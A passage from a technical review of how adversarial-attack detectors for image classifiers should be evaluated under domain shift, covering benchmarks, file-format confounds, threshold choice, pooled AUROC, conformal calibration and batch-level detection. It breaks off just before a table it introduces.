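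The scoring rules matter as much as the images. In OpenOOD's full-spectrum setting, a detector should accept a painting of a known class, as should an attack detector. Zhang and colleagues found that most detectors' AUROC for the harder unknown classes was more than 10 points lower in this setting than in the standard one, falling from 76.0% to 60.8% for a detector based on the classifier's highest class probability. In both settings, a detector still scores better if it rejects a clean photograph of an unknown object. An attack detector should accept that photograph, so an attack evaluator can use the images but has to reverse that part of the scoring.

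BROAD also rewards detectors for rejecting corrupted photographs. Its main task is to separate ordinary ImageNet photographs from every other kind of image, attacked or not. A second task counts only the images that the classifier gets wrong. Guille-Escuret and colleagues tested 20 detection methods on a Vision Transformer classifier, and 19 had a higher AUROC on heavily corrupted, unattacked images than on attacked ones. One method scored 95.6% on the corrupted images and 85.6% on the attacked ones. BROAD counts both scores as successes. If the aim is to detect attacks, however, a threshold low enough to catch most of them would probably also flag many unattacked corrupted photographs.

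BROAD's attacks all start from ordinary photographs, so it has no attacked sketches or paintings. OODRobustBench does attack out-of-distribution images, using a method about 32 times faster than AutoAttack, the combination of attacks that *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted as its standard. Across 706 robustly trained models, the share of images labelled correctly under attack was on average 18 percentage points lower on shifted versions of CIFAR-10 than on the original, and 27 points lower on shifted versions of ImageNet.

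These numbers describe classifiers, but OODRobustBench comes closest to the full grid that a detector test needs because it has clean and attacked images in both familiar and unusual domains. An evaluator could take its clean images, attack the classifier the detector will protect, and record the detector's score for every image. Images of unknown classes would have to come from elsewhere, such as ImageNet-OOD.

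### Keeping some domains unseen

Researchers adjust a detector many times, and each adjustment can fit it a little more closely to the test images. Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers in earlier OOD studies had tuned their methods on the test samples. OpenOOD v1.5 instead provides validation images whose classes don't appear in the test set.

The domains used to tune an attack detector also need to be separate from those used to test it. If developers reduce false alarms on sketches by tuning the detector on other sketches, the result shows that they can adapt it to a domain they know about. To find out how it handles an unexpected kind of image, they need to test it on a domain that played no part in the tuning. Once anyone changes the detector in response to the results, that domain is no longer unseen.

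### A defence tested on 22 datasets

Self-Calibrated Consistency (SCC), which Liu and colleagues introduced, is one of the more widely tested defences for CLIP-style models. It tries to undo an attack and then label the image:

1. It makes a small change to the image that moves its embedding away from where it started.
2. It makes several versions of the result by flipping it and adding noise, and averages the model's predictions to get a provisional label.
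3. It searches for a correction of at most 4/255 that brings the image closer to the text of the provisional label and pushes it away from the nearest competing label.
4. It averages the predictions for several versions of the corrected image.

The researchers tested SCC on 16 public datasets, including everyday objects, aircraft, food, textures and satellite images, and on six medical ones. These are some of their results for attacks with a budget of 1/255. The last two rows use BioMedCLIP and the others use CLIP.

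| Images | Clean accuracy, without SCC | Clean accuracy, with SCC | Attacked accuracy, without SCC | Attacked accuracy, with SCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 public datasets, average | 61.51% | 60.21% | 2.70% | 51.68% |
| EuroSAT satellite images | 42.59% | 41.69% | 0.03% | 20.64% |
| PCAM tissue images | 52.02% | 54.41% | 0.08% | 69.99% |
| Six medical datasets, average | 44.90% | 44.63% | 0.08% | 34.00% |
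| COVID-19 chest X-rays | 72.53% | 68.95% | 0.02% | 57.58% |

This is a good protocol in many respects. The paper reports clean and attacked accuracy for every dataset, and it tests medical images with both CLIP and a model suited to them. The individual results also show differences between datasets that the averages hide. Clean accuracy on the medical datasets barely changed on average, but it fell by 3.6 points on the chest X-rays and rose by 7.2 on knee X-rays.

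SCC was unexpectedly more accurate on attacked PCAM images than on clean ones. PCAM has only two classes, and CLIP's accuracy on the clean images was close to chance. SCC may have done better on attacked images because the attacker used the correct label to compute the perturbation, so a defence that counteracts the perturbation can recover information that the model did not get from the clean image.

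The main tests assumed that the attacker knew CLIP's parameters but had no access to SCC's operations. Liu and colleagues chose several of SCC's settings by trying many values. If they compared those values on the 22 test datasets, none of the datasets was fully unseen.

SCC raises no alarms, so we can't judge from tables like these how it would perform as a detector. It could be turned into one by flagging every image whose label changes after correction. The false positive rate would then be the share of clean images whose labels change. On clean EuroSAT images, accuracy fell by 0.9 points, so at least 0.9% of labels changed, but as with purification, the true share could be higher. To calculate it, the researchers would need to record each clean image's label before and after correction.

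### Differences that have nothing to do with the attack

A detector can appear to recognise attacks when it is responding to how the files were prepared. For example, DIRE, a detector of AI-generated images, used maps of the difference between each image and a diffusion model's reconstruction of it. *AEROBLADE* (2024) reports that DIRE's developers had saved the maps for real images as JPEGs, which lose some detail, and those for generated images as PNGs, which don't. When the maps for generated images were converted to JPEG, DIRE classified the images as real.

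*Fake or JPEG?* (2024) describes a test for this mistake. Detectors trained on JPEG photographs and uncompressed generated images were more likely to classify a generated image as natural after it had been compressed. Compressing real photographs of faces had the same effect, although they had no traces of generation to destroy. The result for generated images therefore doesn't show that compression destroyed such traces.

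A difference in file format between real and generated images may not show up in the overall ranking. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026), heavy compression seemed to improve a reconstruction-based detector because the real images were already JPEGs and the generated ones were PNGs. Lightly compressing all the images in the same way first hardly affected which generators were easiest to detect, but it changed the trend as compression increased, and claims about robustness depend on that trend.

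In attack research, the clean images are often downloaded JPEGs, while the attack program may save its output as PNGs to preserve the perturbation. Evaluators should open, crop and resize every image in the same way and then save both versions as PNGs. They can also run the clean images through the attack program with the perturbation set to zero. If the scores change, the detector is reacting to the processing. As a further precaution, *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports separate results for compressed and uncompressed real images.

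When the domain is compressed images, the test should apply compression and the attack in the order they occur in practice. An attacker might perturb a photograph that is already compressed, or a website might compress every upload after the attack, which could weaken the perturbation.

Colour depth can also reveal an attack. Attack programs calculate with fractions, so a colour value of 120 may become 123.4, while a clean 8-bit image contains only whole numbers. Evaluators should round the attacked image, save it, reopen it and check that the attack still works. Most classifiers receive greyscale images such as X-rays as three identical colour channels. An ordinary attack changes each channel separately, which adds faint colour, so a detector could catch every attacked X-ray just by looking for colour. To prevent this, the attack should make the same change to all three channels. If the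 original scan has 4,096 grey levels and the classifier uses 256, the report should state which scale the perturbation budget refers to.

Resolution can affect scores even when the content stays the same. In an example from ImageNet-OOD, zooming in slightly on a photograph of an ostrich barely changed the classifier's confidence, from 1.00 to 0.98, but two OOD detectors ranked the picture nearly 40 percentage points lower relative to the images in ImageNet-OOD. If a domain consists of small images that have to be enlarged, evaluators can shrink some ordinary photographs to the same size and enlarge them again. Any false alarms on those photographs come from the resizing.

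BROAD has a good example of such a control. One of its sets contains 2,000 COCO pictures, each showing at least two ImageNet classes. To check that detectors weren't flagging these pictures simply because they came from COCO, Guille-Escuret and colleagues made a similar set with only one class per picture. Every detector they tried did little better than chance on it, so the extra classes were the main reason detectors flagged pictures in the first set.

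Duplicates in the pretraining data can make a detector look better than it is. If a generator has seen a test sketch, it may redraw that sketch unusually well, and the false positive rate will be too low. Evaluators should therefore remove exact and near copies where they can search the training data. Other images in the same style will remain. In an earlier study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed images from LAION-200M that closely resembled several test sets, but at least 6.4% of the rest were still renditions. The generator's remaining familiarity with the style is not necessarily a flaw in the test, because it will also help the detector in service if users' drawings resemble those on the web, but the report should mention it.

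### A test plan with five domains

Suppose a photo site uses an ImageNet classifier and the MirrorCheck-style detector described above. Its users mostly upload photographs, but also some artwork and pictures of objects that don't belong to any of the classifier's classes.

| Domain | Source | Clean images | Attacked images | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | ImageNet validation set | 5,000 | 1,000 | known during development |
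| Compressed photographs | the same photographs at three JPEG settings | 15,000 | 3,000 | known during development |
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | ImageNet-R | 5,000 | 1,000 | known during development |
| Sketches | ImageNet-Sketch | 5,000 | 1,000 | unseen until the end |
| Unknown objects | ImageNet-OOD | 5,000 | 1,000 | unseen until the end |

The site would use another 10,000 ordinary photographs to set the threshold, and separate photographs and renditions for development. The first four domains should use the same 200 classes, those in ImageNet-R, so that a difference in results between paintings and sketches doesn't come from a different mix of objects. ImageNet-R needs sorting by hand, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 5% of its images belong to the opposite domain. It also includes some sketches, which would spoil the unseen test if left in.

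With 5,000 clean images, a measured false positive rate of 1% has a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. A detector would have to pass about 3,300 clean images without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below the 0.09% limit from the earlier base-rate example. Even with 5,000 images, one false alarm would be too many. The 15,000 compressed files show how the false positive rate changes with compression, but they don't give three times the certainty of 5,000 because they show the same photographs.

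An attack counts only if the classifier labelled the image correctly beforehand, so the number of images to attack depends on the classifier. The ImageNet-trained ResNet50 in Averly and Chao's tests labelled only 24.1% of sketches correctly. At that accuracy, 5,000 sketches would provide about 1,205 to attack, and at least 83% of the attacks would have to succeed to give 1,000 successful attacks. With 1,000, the site can measure the detection rate to within about three percentage points. For the compressed photographs, the site should attack the same 1,000 photographs at all three settings, chosen from those the classifier labels correctly at all three.

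This selection leaves out every image that the classifier misclassified, so the images chosen for attack are easier than the full clean set of 5,000. Evaluators should therefore compare the attacked images with their own clean originals as well as with the full set.

The unknown objects have no correct label, so attacks on them need a different definition of success. The attacker could choose a random target class for each picture, and the attack would succeed if the classifier switched to that class. These results belong in a separate row and shouldn't be averaged with those from the other four domains.

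## Setting the threshold and scoring each domain

The photo site in the test plan now has a score for every clean and attacked image, but its operators must still decide which scores count as alarms and how to summarise the results. The same detector can look excellent or unusable depending on these two choices.

An invented example with two domains shows why. Suppose the detector's scores for clean photographs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, or N(0,1) for short. Scores for attacked photographs follow N(3,1). At a threshold of 1.645:

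FPR = 1 − Φ(1.645) = 5%

TPR = 1 − Φ(1.645 − 3) = 91%

If two normal distributions have unit variance and means d apart, AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. For d = 3, AUROC is 98%.

Suppose pencil lines raise the score of every sketch by 1.5, attacked or not. Clean sketches then follow N(1.5,1) and attacked sketches N(4.5,1). The means are still 3 apart, so AUROC among sketches is still 98%. But the threshold is now barely above the mean score for clean sketches, so the detector flags 44% of them.

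### Three ways to set the threshold

The site could keep the threshold it set on photographs, set another one on a separate collection of clean sketches, or pick one after looking at the test results.

| Source of the threshold | Threshold for sketches | FPR on sketches | TPR on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs (frozen) | 1.645 | 44% | 99.8% |
| Separate clean sketches (per-domain) | about 3.145 | about 5% | about 91% |
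| The test sketches themselves | about 3.145 | 5% by construction | about 91% |

Testing with a frozen threshold shows what would happen if sketches began to arrive and nobody had prepared for them. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) does this for detectors of AI-generated art, choosing a threshold on validation images and keeping it fixed for all later tests.

Setting a separate threshold for each domain shows how well the detector could do if the site had clean examples of each one. *USAD* (2026), which detects attacks in batches of images, includes a test that resets the threshold so that only 1%, 3% or 5% of clean batches from a shifted dataset raise an alarm. To use a separate threshold for sketches, the site would also have to recognise which uploads are sketches. If it applied the sketch threshold to photographs by mistake, it would catch only 44% of attacked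 photographs instead of 91%.

Some methods adjust the threshold using a small sample from the new domain. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (Yang, Goenawan and colleagues, 2026) does this for detectors of AI-generated images. Its derivation assumes that the fake images change while the real ones stay much the same. For an attack detector, the equivalent assumption is that clean images stay much the same, which is false when the new domain is sketches.

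### Why a threshold chosen on test data flatters the detector

A threshold chosen on the test sketches relies on information that the site wouldn't have in advance, even though the last two rows of the table look almost identical. A paper that reported "TPR at 5% FPR" from each domain's own test scores would give 91% for both photographs and sketches, and would leave out the 44%.

Choosing the threshold this way also fits it to chance features of the test images. Suppose the site has 20 clean test sketches and picks the threshold that flags exactly one of them. The reported FPR is 5%, but the expected rate on new sketches is 2/21, or 9.5%. With 1,000 test sketches and 50 flagged, the expected rate is 51/1001, or 5.1%. A large test therefore nearly eliminates this problem, but the hidden shift in scores remains.

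Bengio, Mariéthoz and Keller (2005) argue in *The Expected Performance Curve* that reading a result from a test ROC curve amounts to tuning the threshold on the test data, because each point on the curve corresponds to a threshold. In their speaker verification example, one model's test curve looked better throughout, but the other model had the lower average error when they chose the thresholds on separate data. They propose choosing a threshold on development data for each trade-off between false positives and false negatives, then plotting the resulting test errors.

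Setting thresholds on the test data is still common. *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026), on AI-generated images, calculates accuracy at the threshold that best separates real and generated images in the evaluation set. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026), on AI-generated text, takes its main results from each test ROC curve but also tests frozen thresholds. The researchers set the thresholds of eight detectors to flag at most 5% of human-written texts in a development set. At these thresholds, the detectors flagged between 3.87% and 30.20% of human-written texts on another benchmark.

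*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) found the same pattern in detectors that monitor language models. The researchers moved each detector between 20 domains, giving 380 ordered pairs. AUROC was at least 0.79 for every pair. Thresholds set for an FPR of 5% in one domain gave a median FPR of 7% in the others, but about one pair in 20 had an FPR above 26%. These results are for text, so we can't use them to estimate how far image scores move, but they show that a detector can still rank inputs well in a new domain when its threshold no longer gives the intended FPR.

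Khan and Jion (2025), in *Fixed-Threshold Evaluation of a Hybrid CNN-ViT for AI-Generated Image Detection*, set thresholds on unprocessed images and used the same thresholds on compressed, blurred and shrunken copies. After compression to JPEG quality 60, one detector's accuracy fell from 93.33% to 61.49%, while another's fell only from 92.86% to 88.36%, reversing their ranking. They argue that choosing a new threshold for each kind of processing makes detectors look more robust than they are.

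A fall like the first could happen because compression moved all the scores past the threshold, or because it destroyed the traces that separated real images from generated ones. Reporting accuracy at both the best threshold and the frozen one would help distinguish these causes. In the sketch example, accuracy on an equal mix of clean and attacked sketches is 78% at the frozen threshold and 93% at the best one. The best possible accuracy on photographs is also 93%, so the misplaced threshold accounts for the whole loss.

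### Pooled results depend on the mixture

Suppose the site puts photographs and sketches into one test set. Pooled AUROC then compares every attacked image with every clean one, including images from different domains. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on bias in clinical prediction, gives the formula for two groups, which is a weighted average of four AUROCs:

| Clean images | Attacked images | AUROC |
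|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Photographs | 98.3% |
| Sketches | Sketches | 98.3% |
| Photographs | Sketches | 99.9% |
| Sketches | Photographs | 85.6% |

Each row's weight is the fraction of clean images that come from its clean domain multiplied by the fraction of attacked images that come from its attacked domain. If half of the clean images and half of the attacked images are sketches, all four weights are 1/4 and the pooled AUROC is 95.5%. If 5% of each are sketches, the pooled AUROC is 97.8%.

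The problem is clearest in the last row, where an attacked photograph outscores a clean sketch only 86% of the time. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, proposed reporting this kind of comparison separately. They studied toxic comment detection, where a model may score harmless comments that mention an identity group above toxic comments that don't. A low value indicates that many thresholds will produce false positives in that group. Reporting the value separately also prevents a larger group from masking it.

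Pooling can even change which detector seems better. A second detector might separate attacked from clean images slightly less well, with means 2.5 apart, but give sketches and photographs the same scores. Its AUROC would be 96.1% in each domain, below the first detector's 98.3%. On a pooled test with equal numbers of photographs and sketches, its AUROC would still be 96.1%, while the first detector's would be 95.5%. The second detector has the higher pooled AUROC whenever sketches make up between about 26% and 74% of both the clean and the attacked images.

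*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) proves that such reversals can be hard to rule out, because one score can beat another in every group, and in every mixture of a few groups, yet lose when all the groups are mixed. The paper also looks for reversals in real data, comparing 35 measures of a language model's uncertainty on four tasks. In 66 of the 595 pairs, one measure was ahead on every task but behind on some mixture of tasks.

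They found fewer reversals with images. They compared confidence scores meant to reveal a classifier's mistakes on ImageNet-C, treating each of its 15 corruptions as a group. In 14 comparisons, one score beat the other on every corruption in the first half of the data. In the second half, they could guarantee that 10 of these leads held for every possible mixture of the corruptions, found one reversal of at least 0.05 AUROC, and left three unresolved.

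Averaging each domain's AUROC avoids this dependence on the mixture, but the average in our example is 98.3%, which does not show the shift at all. Movahhedrad and colleagues explain that such an average suits a system that only ranks images within a domain, but the photo site compares every upload with the same threshold.

A pooled false positive rate can also hide differences between domains. When 5% of the images are sketches, the frozen threshold flags 7% of all clean images, which looks only slightly above the intended 5%. If the site tried to fix this by calibrating on a mixture that is half sketches, a threshold of about 2.80 would flag 5% of clean images overall, but 9.7% of clean sketches and only 0.3% of clean photographs. It would also miss 42% of attacked photographs.

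The worst-domain figure, 44%, makes the problem obvious. It is less reliable when there are many small domains, because chance will make one of them look bad. If a detector had a true FPR of 5% in each of 20 domains and the site tested 200 clean images from each, the highest measured rate would typically be about 8%. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* reports the 95th percentile for this reason. An evaluator with only a few domains can name the worst one and give its margin of error. The worst-domain figure covers only the domains tested, so leaving out a difficult one improves it.

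### A minimum results table

To complete the example, suppose the classifier correctly labels 80% of clean photographs and 60% of clean sketches, and the detector flags correctly and incorrectly labelled images at the same rate.

| Domain | FPR, frozen threshold | TPR, frozen threshold | TPR at 1% FPR, own threshold | Clean accuracy without detector | Clean accuracy after rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
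| Photographs | 5% | 91% | 75% | 80% | 76% |
| Sketches (worst FPR) | 44% | 99.8% | 75% | 60% | 33% |

The FPR at the frozen threshold is the rate at which the detector will wrongly flag users' clean sketches. An evaluation should report the TPR too, because an unfamiliar domain can also lower scores, as the house numbers did. If pencil lines lowered every score by 1.5, the detector would flag fewer than 0.1% of clean sketches but catch only 44% of attacks on them. In *REALIS* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI-generated images, a detector called LASTED had a pooled AUROC of 0.81 but caught only 12% of generated images at the usual threshold of 0.5, because it scored nearly all images, real and generated, below 0.5.

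TPR at a low FPR shows whether the detector could work with a corrected threshold. The evaluator should set that threshold on some of the domain's clean images and measure the result on others. In our example both domains give 75%, so the detector still separates attacked sketches from clean ones and only the threshold is wrong. If the figure for sketches were 20%, the scores of clean and attacked sketches would overlap too much for a new threshold to help.

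AUROC can't replace this column. The example detector has an AUROC of 98%, but it catches 75% of attacks at an FPR of 1% and only 46% at 0.1%. Stricter thresholds also widen the relative gap between domains. A frozen threshold that flags 1% of clean photographs flags 20% of clean sketches, while one that flags 0.1% of clean photographs flags 5.6% of clean sketches, which is 56 times the rate.

Khan and Jion's results on art and graphics show that the choice of measure can change a ranking. Their hybrid detector had the highest AUROC, 0.937, and their convolutional network the lowest, 0.905. At a threshold meant to give an FPR of about 1%, the convolutional network was 71% accurate and the hybrid 58%. However, the test had only 195 images, of which roughly 87 would have been real, so a single false alarm would push the FPR above 1%. The reversal may not hold in a larger test.

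Clean accuracy after rejections is the share of all clean images that the classifier labels correctly and the detector lets through:

clean accuracy after rejections = classifier accuracy × (1 − FPR on correctly labelled images)

*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa et al., 2025) reports this figure for a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a classifier's internal layers. The CIFAR-10 classifier was 92.49% accurate on clean images. With the detector set to an FPR of 5%, 88.70% of clean images received the right label and passed the detector. At an FPR of 50%, only 48.70% did.

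At an FPR of 5%, correctly labelled images made up 3.79 percentage points of the rejections, and mislabelled images made up the other 1.2 points or so. The detector therefore flagged about 4% of the images that the classifier labelled correctly and 16% of those it mislabelled. By Averly and Chao's standard, the detector was right to flag the mislabelled images.

### Accuracy on a half-attacked test set

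Many papers test on equal numbers of clean and attacked images and report accuracy, which is then the average of the TPR and the share of clean images that pass:

accuracy = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2

On sketches, the frozen threshold scores 78% because an almost perfect TPR offsets the false alarms on 44% of clean sketches. But if one sketch in 1,000 were attacked, the detector would classify only 56% of sketches correctly. MirrorCheck's threshold rule is also biased in this way, since it lets a high TPR offset frequent false alarms.

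Yun and colleagues show how the attack share affects the choice of threshold. They count a clean image as a success if it gets the right label and passes, and an attacked image as a success if the detector flags it or the classifier labels it correctly anyway. These are their results for a simple one-step attack:

| FPR setting | Accuracy, 50% attacked | Accuracy, 1% attacked | Accuracy, 0.1% attacked |
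|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81.60% | 91.57% | 91.75% |
| 5% | 90.04% | 88.56% | 88.53% |
| 10% | 90.93% | 84.73% | 84.61% |
| 20% | 87.74% | 76.30% | 76.09% |

On the half-attacked set, the best setting flags one clean image in ten. With 1% or fewer attacked, the strictest setting is best.

Precision and F1, which combines precision and TPR, both depend on the base rate of attacks. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* reports both on a set in which half the inputs are attacked, so both would be lower where attacks are rare.

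Accuracy can mislead even when the test set has a realistic base rate of attacks. If one image in 1,000 were attacked, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate. Reporting the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) separately lets readers calculate how the detector would perform on their own mix of attacked and clean images.

### How certain the numbers are

If a detector flags 50 of 1,000 clean sketches, the measured FPR is 5%. The usual 95% margin of error is

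1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1000) = 0.0135

or about 1.4 percentage points either way. The Wilson interval, a standard formula that works better for small rates, runs from 3.8% to 6.5%.

The simple formula fails when there are no false alarms, because it gives a margin of zero. Suppose the detector passes all 300 clean sketches. A detector with a true FPR of 1% would do this about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The result therefore rules out only rates above about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the FPR after n clean images without a false alarm is 3/n.

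The threshold is uncertain too, because it is set from a limited number of calibration images. Yun and colleagues repeatedly drew calibration sets of different sizes, set the threshold for a 5% FPR each time, and measured the resulting FPR on the same 5,000 separate images.

| Calibration images | Average FPR | Standard deviation | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.25% | 2.00 points | 8.32% |
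| 500 | 5.50% | 0.89 points | 7.12% |
| 1,000 | 5.31% | 0.59 points | 6.20% |
| 2,500 | 5.51% | 0.25 points | 5.76% |

With 100 calibration images, an unlucky sample could produce an FPR above 8% even if the domain stays the same. If the site calibrates on 1,000 clean photographs and tests 1,000 clean sketches, sampling error from the two sets combined gives a margin of about 1.9 points. A measured FPR of 6.5% on the sketches would then be weak evidence of a shift, while 44% would clearly show one.

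*Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) proposes reporting a conservative estimate of the false positive rate (FPR) instead of the measured value. The user chooses how much risk of underestimating the true rate to accept.

### Conformal calibration and its limits

Conformal calibration is a way of setting the threshold that comes with a guarantee about false positives. It works with any detector score:

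1. Finish the detector, then score n clean images that played no part in building it.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For a target FPR of α, calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.
4. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold and flag any new image that scores above it.

With 999 calibration images and a target of 5%, k is 950. A new clean image brings the number of scores to 1,000. If nothing distinguishes it from the calibration images, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000. The detector flags the image only if its score is in the top 50, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%. This bound holds even if the scores don't follow a bell curve or the detector is poor.

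The number of calibration images limits how strict the target can be. If k is larger than n, no calibration score is high enough to serve as the threshold, and the detector can't flag anything. For the 0.09% limit from the base-rate example, the site would need at least 1,111 clean images.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the site might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that this may not satisfy someone who has only one set, since an unlucky set can produce too many false alarms for as long as it is used. They developed a stricter method that keeps the false-alarm rate within its limit for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but it can miss more outliers.

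The ranking argument assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration images and the new image wouldn't change the probability of any particular sequence of scores. Random photographs from the same source satisfy this assumption, but a sketch violates it because its score tends to rank near the top. In the running example, a clean sketch has a 44% chance of scoring above the threshold that 5% of clean photographs exceed.

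Yun and colleagues set a conformal threshold for an FPR of 5%. On 5,000 new images from the same source, the detector flagged 5.58%, with a 95% interval of 4.98% to 6.25%. The rate stayed close to 5% when they changed the brightness or contrast of clean images, but rose to 35.00% with added noise and 78.78% with pixelation. Recalibrating on clean images altered in the same way brought every rate back to between 4.50% and 5.36%, but this requires knowing about the new domain and collecting examples from it first.

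*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) bounds how badly the guarantee can fail using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. In the example, this distance is 0.55 between the scores of clean photographs and those of clean sketches, so the FPR on sketches can be at most 60% (5% plus 55%). The actual FPR is 44%. According to the paper, estimating this distance is impractical without knowing the distributions themselves, so the site couldn't simply calculate such a bound for a domain it had never seen.

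The guarantee can fail even when every image looks familiar. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that a change in the mix of classes is enough to break the guarantee for conformal classifiers. An attack detector could have the same problem. If it flagged 2% of clean cat photographs and 8% of clean dog photographs, its FPR would be 5% on an equal mix but 7.4% if dogs made up 90% of the uploads.

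## What has been measured on clean shifted images

The sketch scores above were invented to illustrate how badly a frozen threshold could fail. Some papers have tested real detectors, and they report false positive rates from under 1% to nearly 90%. These rates are not all comparable, because some papers count an alarm as correct on the same kind of image where others count it as an error.

### Testing a batch at a time

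*USAD* tests whether a batch of incoming images, taken as a whole, could have come from the same source as a reference set of clean images. It compares the two sets using the classifier's features, the numbers that the network computes just before it chooses a label.

One of its two statistics, variance discrepancy (VD), compares how spread out the features are:

V = 1 − average of ℓ(f(x), f(x′))

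VD = (V_reference − V_batch)²

Here f(x) is the list of features for image x, and ℓ is a similarity that equals 1 when two images have identical features and approaches 0 as the distance between their features grows. The average covers all pairs of different images in a set.

The other statistic, perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD), measures feature stability. The method adds random noise to each image 200 times, records how the features vary, and compares the patterns of variation in the two sets. Attacked images tend to lie near the boundary between two classes, so noise should affect their features differently from those of clean images.

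To set a threshold, the method pools the batch with the reference set, splits the pool at random many times, and recalculates the statistic for each split. It raises an alarm if the original statistic is higher than about 95% of the recalculated values. If the batch comes from the same source as the reference set, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%.

The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10.1, using a CIFAR-10 classifier, reference sets of 100 images and batches of 50. For comparison, they used CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD at a budget of 4/255. The last column shows the detection rate after they reset the threshold to flag only 1% of the clean CIFAR-10.1 batches.

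| Statistic | Clean CIFAR-10.1 batches flagged | PGD batches flagged | PGD batches flagged, threshold reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCD | 7.77% | 100% | 99.57% |
| VD | 9.75% | 100% | 99.93% |

In a separate test on clean CIFAR-10 batches, PCD flagged 5.6% and VD 6.0%, so the shift seems to have added about two percentage points for PCD and four for VD. The paper doesn't give a CIFAR-10.1 result for its recommended detector, which combines the two statistics.

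These are good results, but the shift is mild because both datasets come from the same source, and the paper treats it as small and acceptable. The rates are also less certain than the number of batches suggests. The researchers tested 3,000 batches of 50 photographs, but CIFAR-10.1 has only 2,000, so each would have appeared about 75 times on average.

### A different batch may not be an attacked one

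*USAD* explicitly warns that it tests for a difference in distribution, not for an attack. A harmless change in the spread or stability of the features can also raise an alarm, so the reference set has to represent the images the system will receive.

Even a batch of familiar photographs can fail this test. Suppose two images of the same class have a similarity of 0.8 and two of different classes have a similarity of 0.1. V is then about 0.84 for a batch with five images from each of ten classes, but 0.2 for a batch of 50 dog photographs. These similarities are invented, but the difference of 0.64 is far larger than the changes of 0.05 to 0.14 that the researchers measured for real attacks with a budget of 1/255.

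The false alarm rate also depends on batch size. The researchers prove that, as the batch and the reference set grow together, VD becomes almost certain to detect any fixed difference in spread, whatever its cause. If CIFAR-10.1 has even a slightly different spread from CIFAR-10, large enough clean samples would nearly always raise an alarm.

They suggest testing whether the two sources are close enough, rather than identical. The reset thresholds show that this could work for CIFAR-10.1, but a tolerance that suits new photographs of the same classes may be far too small for sketches.

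### Diluted batches and adaptive attacks

The 100% detection rates are for batches of attacked images, but real batches would usually contain few attacked images or none. The researchers also mixed clean CIFAR-10 images into batches of 50, using the same attack and budget.

| Attacked share of the batch | PCD | VD | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 14.2% | 99.8% | 90.0% |
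| 20% | 6.6% | 77.8% | 35.0% |
| 0% | 5.6% | 6.0% | 3.8% |

PCD flagged 6.6% of 50-image batches containing ten attacked images, slightly below its rate for clean CIFAR-10.1 batches. A mild clean shift therefore affected this statistic about as much as an attack on a fifth of the batch. In another test, with an attack budget of 8/255, the combined detector flagged only 6.7% of 1,000-image batches in which 1% of images were attacked. If one image in 1,000 is attacked, about 95% of 50-image batches contain no attacked images.

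When attackers knew the detector, an adaptive version of PGD reduced the combined detection rate from 100% to 81.8% for batches of ten, but the rate was at least 99.8% for batches of 20 or more. VD alone detected only 18.6% of batches of ten and 61.4% of batches of 50.

A different adaptive attack, based on Carlini–Wagner, did better against the combined detector, which caught only 44.8% of batches of 50. Carlini–Wagner is designed to keep the perturbation as small as possible. The average perturbation had an L2 length of 0.072, while a budget of 4/255 allows up to 0.87 on a CIFAR-10 image, so there was much less to detect. A detector that checked images one at a time caught none of these attacks when the attacker targeted it in the same way. All of these attacks were on CIFAR-10 images, so they don't show how well the method detects attacks on shifted images.

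A false alarm rate for batches also isn't comparable with one for images. A million clean images make 20,000 batches of 50, so a rate of 7.77% gives 1,554 false alarms, far fewer than the 10,000 from a detector that checks images one at a time with a false alarm rate of 1%. But if the operator holds every image in each flagged batch, it holds 77,700 clean images.

### Corruptions judged one image at a time

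Yun and colleagues' detector tests each image separately, and its results vary much more. Its false positive rate was 6.46% on blurred images, close to the intended 5%. The rate was also close to 5% when brightness or contrast changed, but far higher on noisy and pixelated images.

One possible reason is the way the detector combines its two scores. For the first, small networks try to rebuild the outputs of the classifier's earlier layers from those of its last internal layer. Large errors concentrated in a few layers give a high score. For the second, the detector alters the image slightly and measures how much the classifier's answer changes compared with its internal features. It converts both scores to a standard normal scale, based on clean images, and adds their squares:

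s(x) = r² + l²

Squaring makes an unusually low score as suspicious as a high one. If the two scores were independent on clean images, the threshold for a 5% FPR would be about 6. An image whose layers fit together unusually well, with r = −2.5, would exceed that threshold regardless of its other score. A new domain can therefore cause false alarms by moving either score in either direction.

Another experiment added random noise to clean images and kept only those whose predicted label stayed the same. The table shows how many of these the detector flagged.

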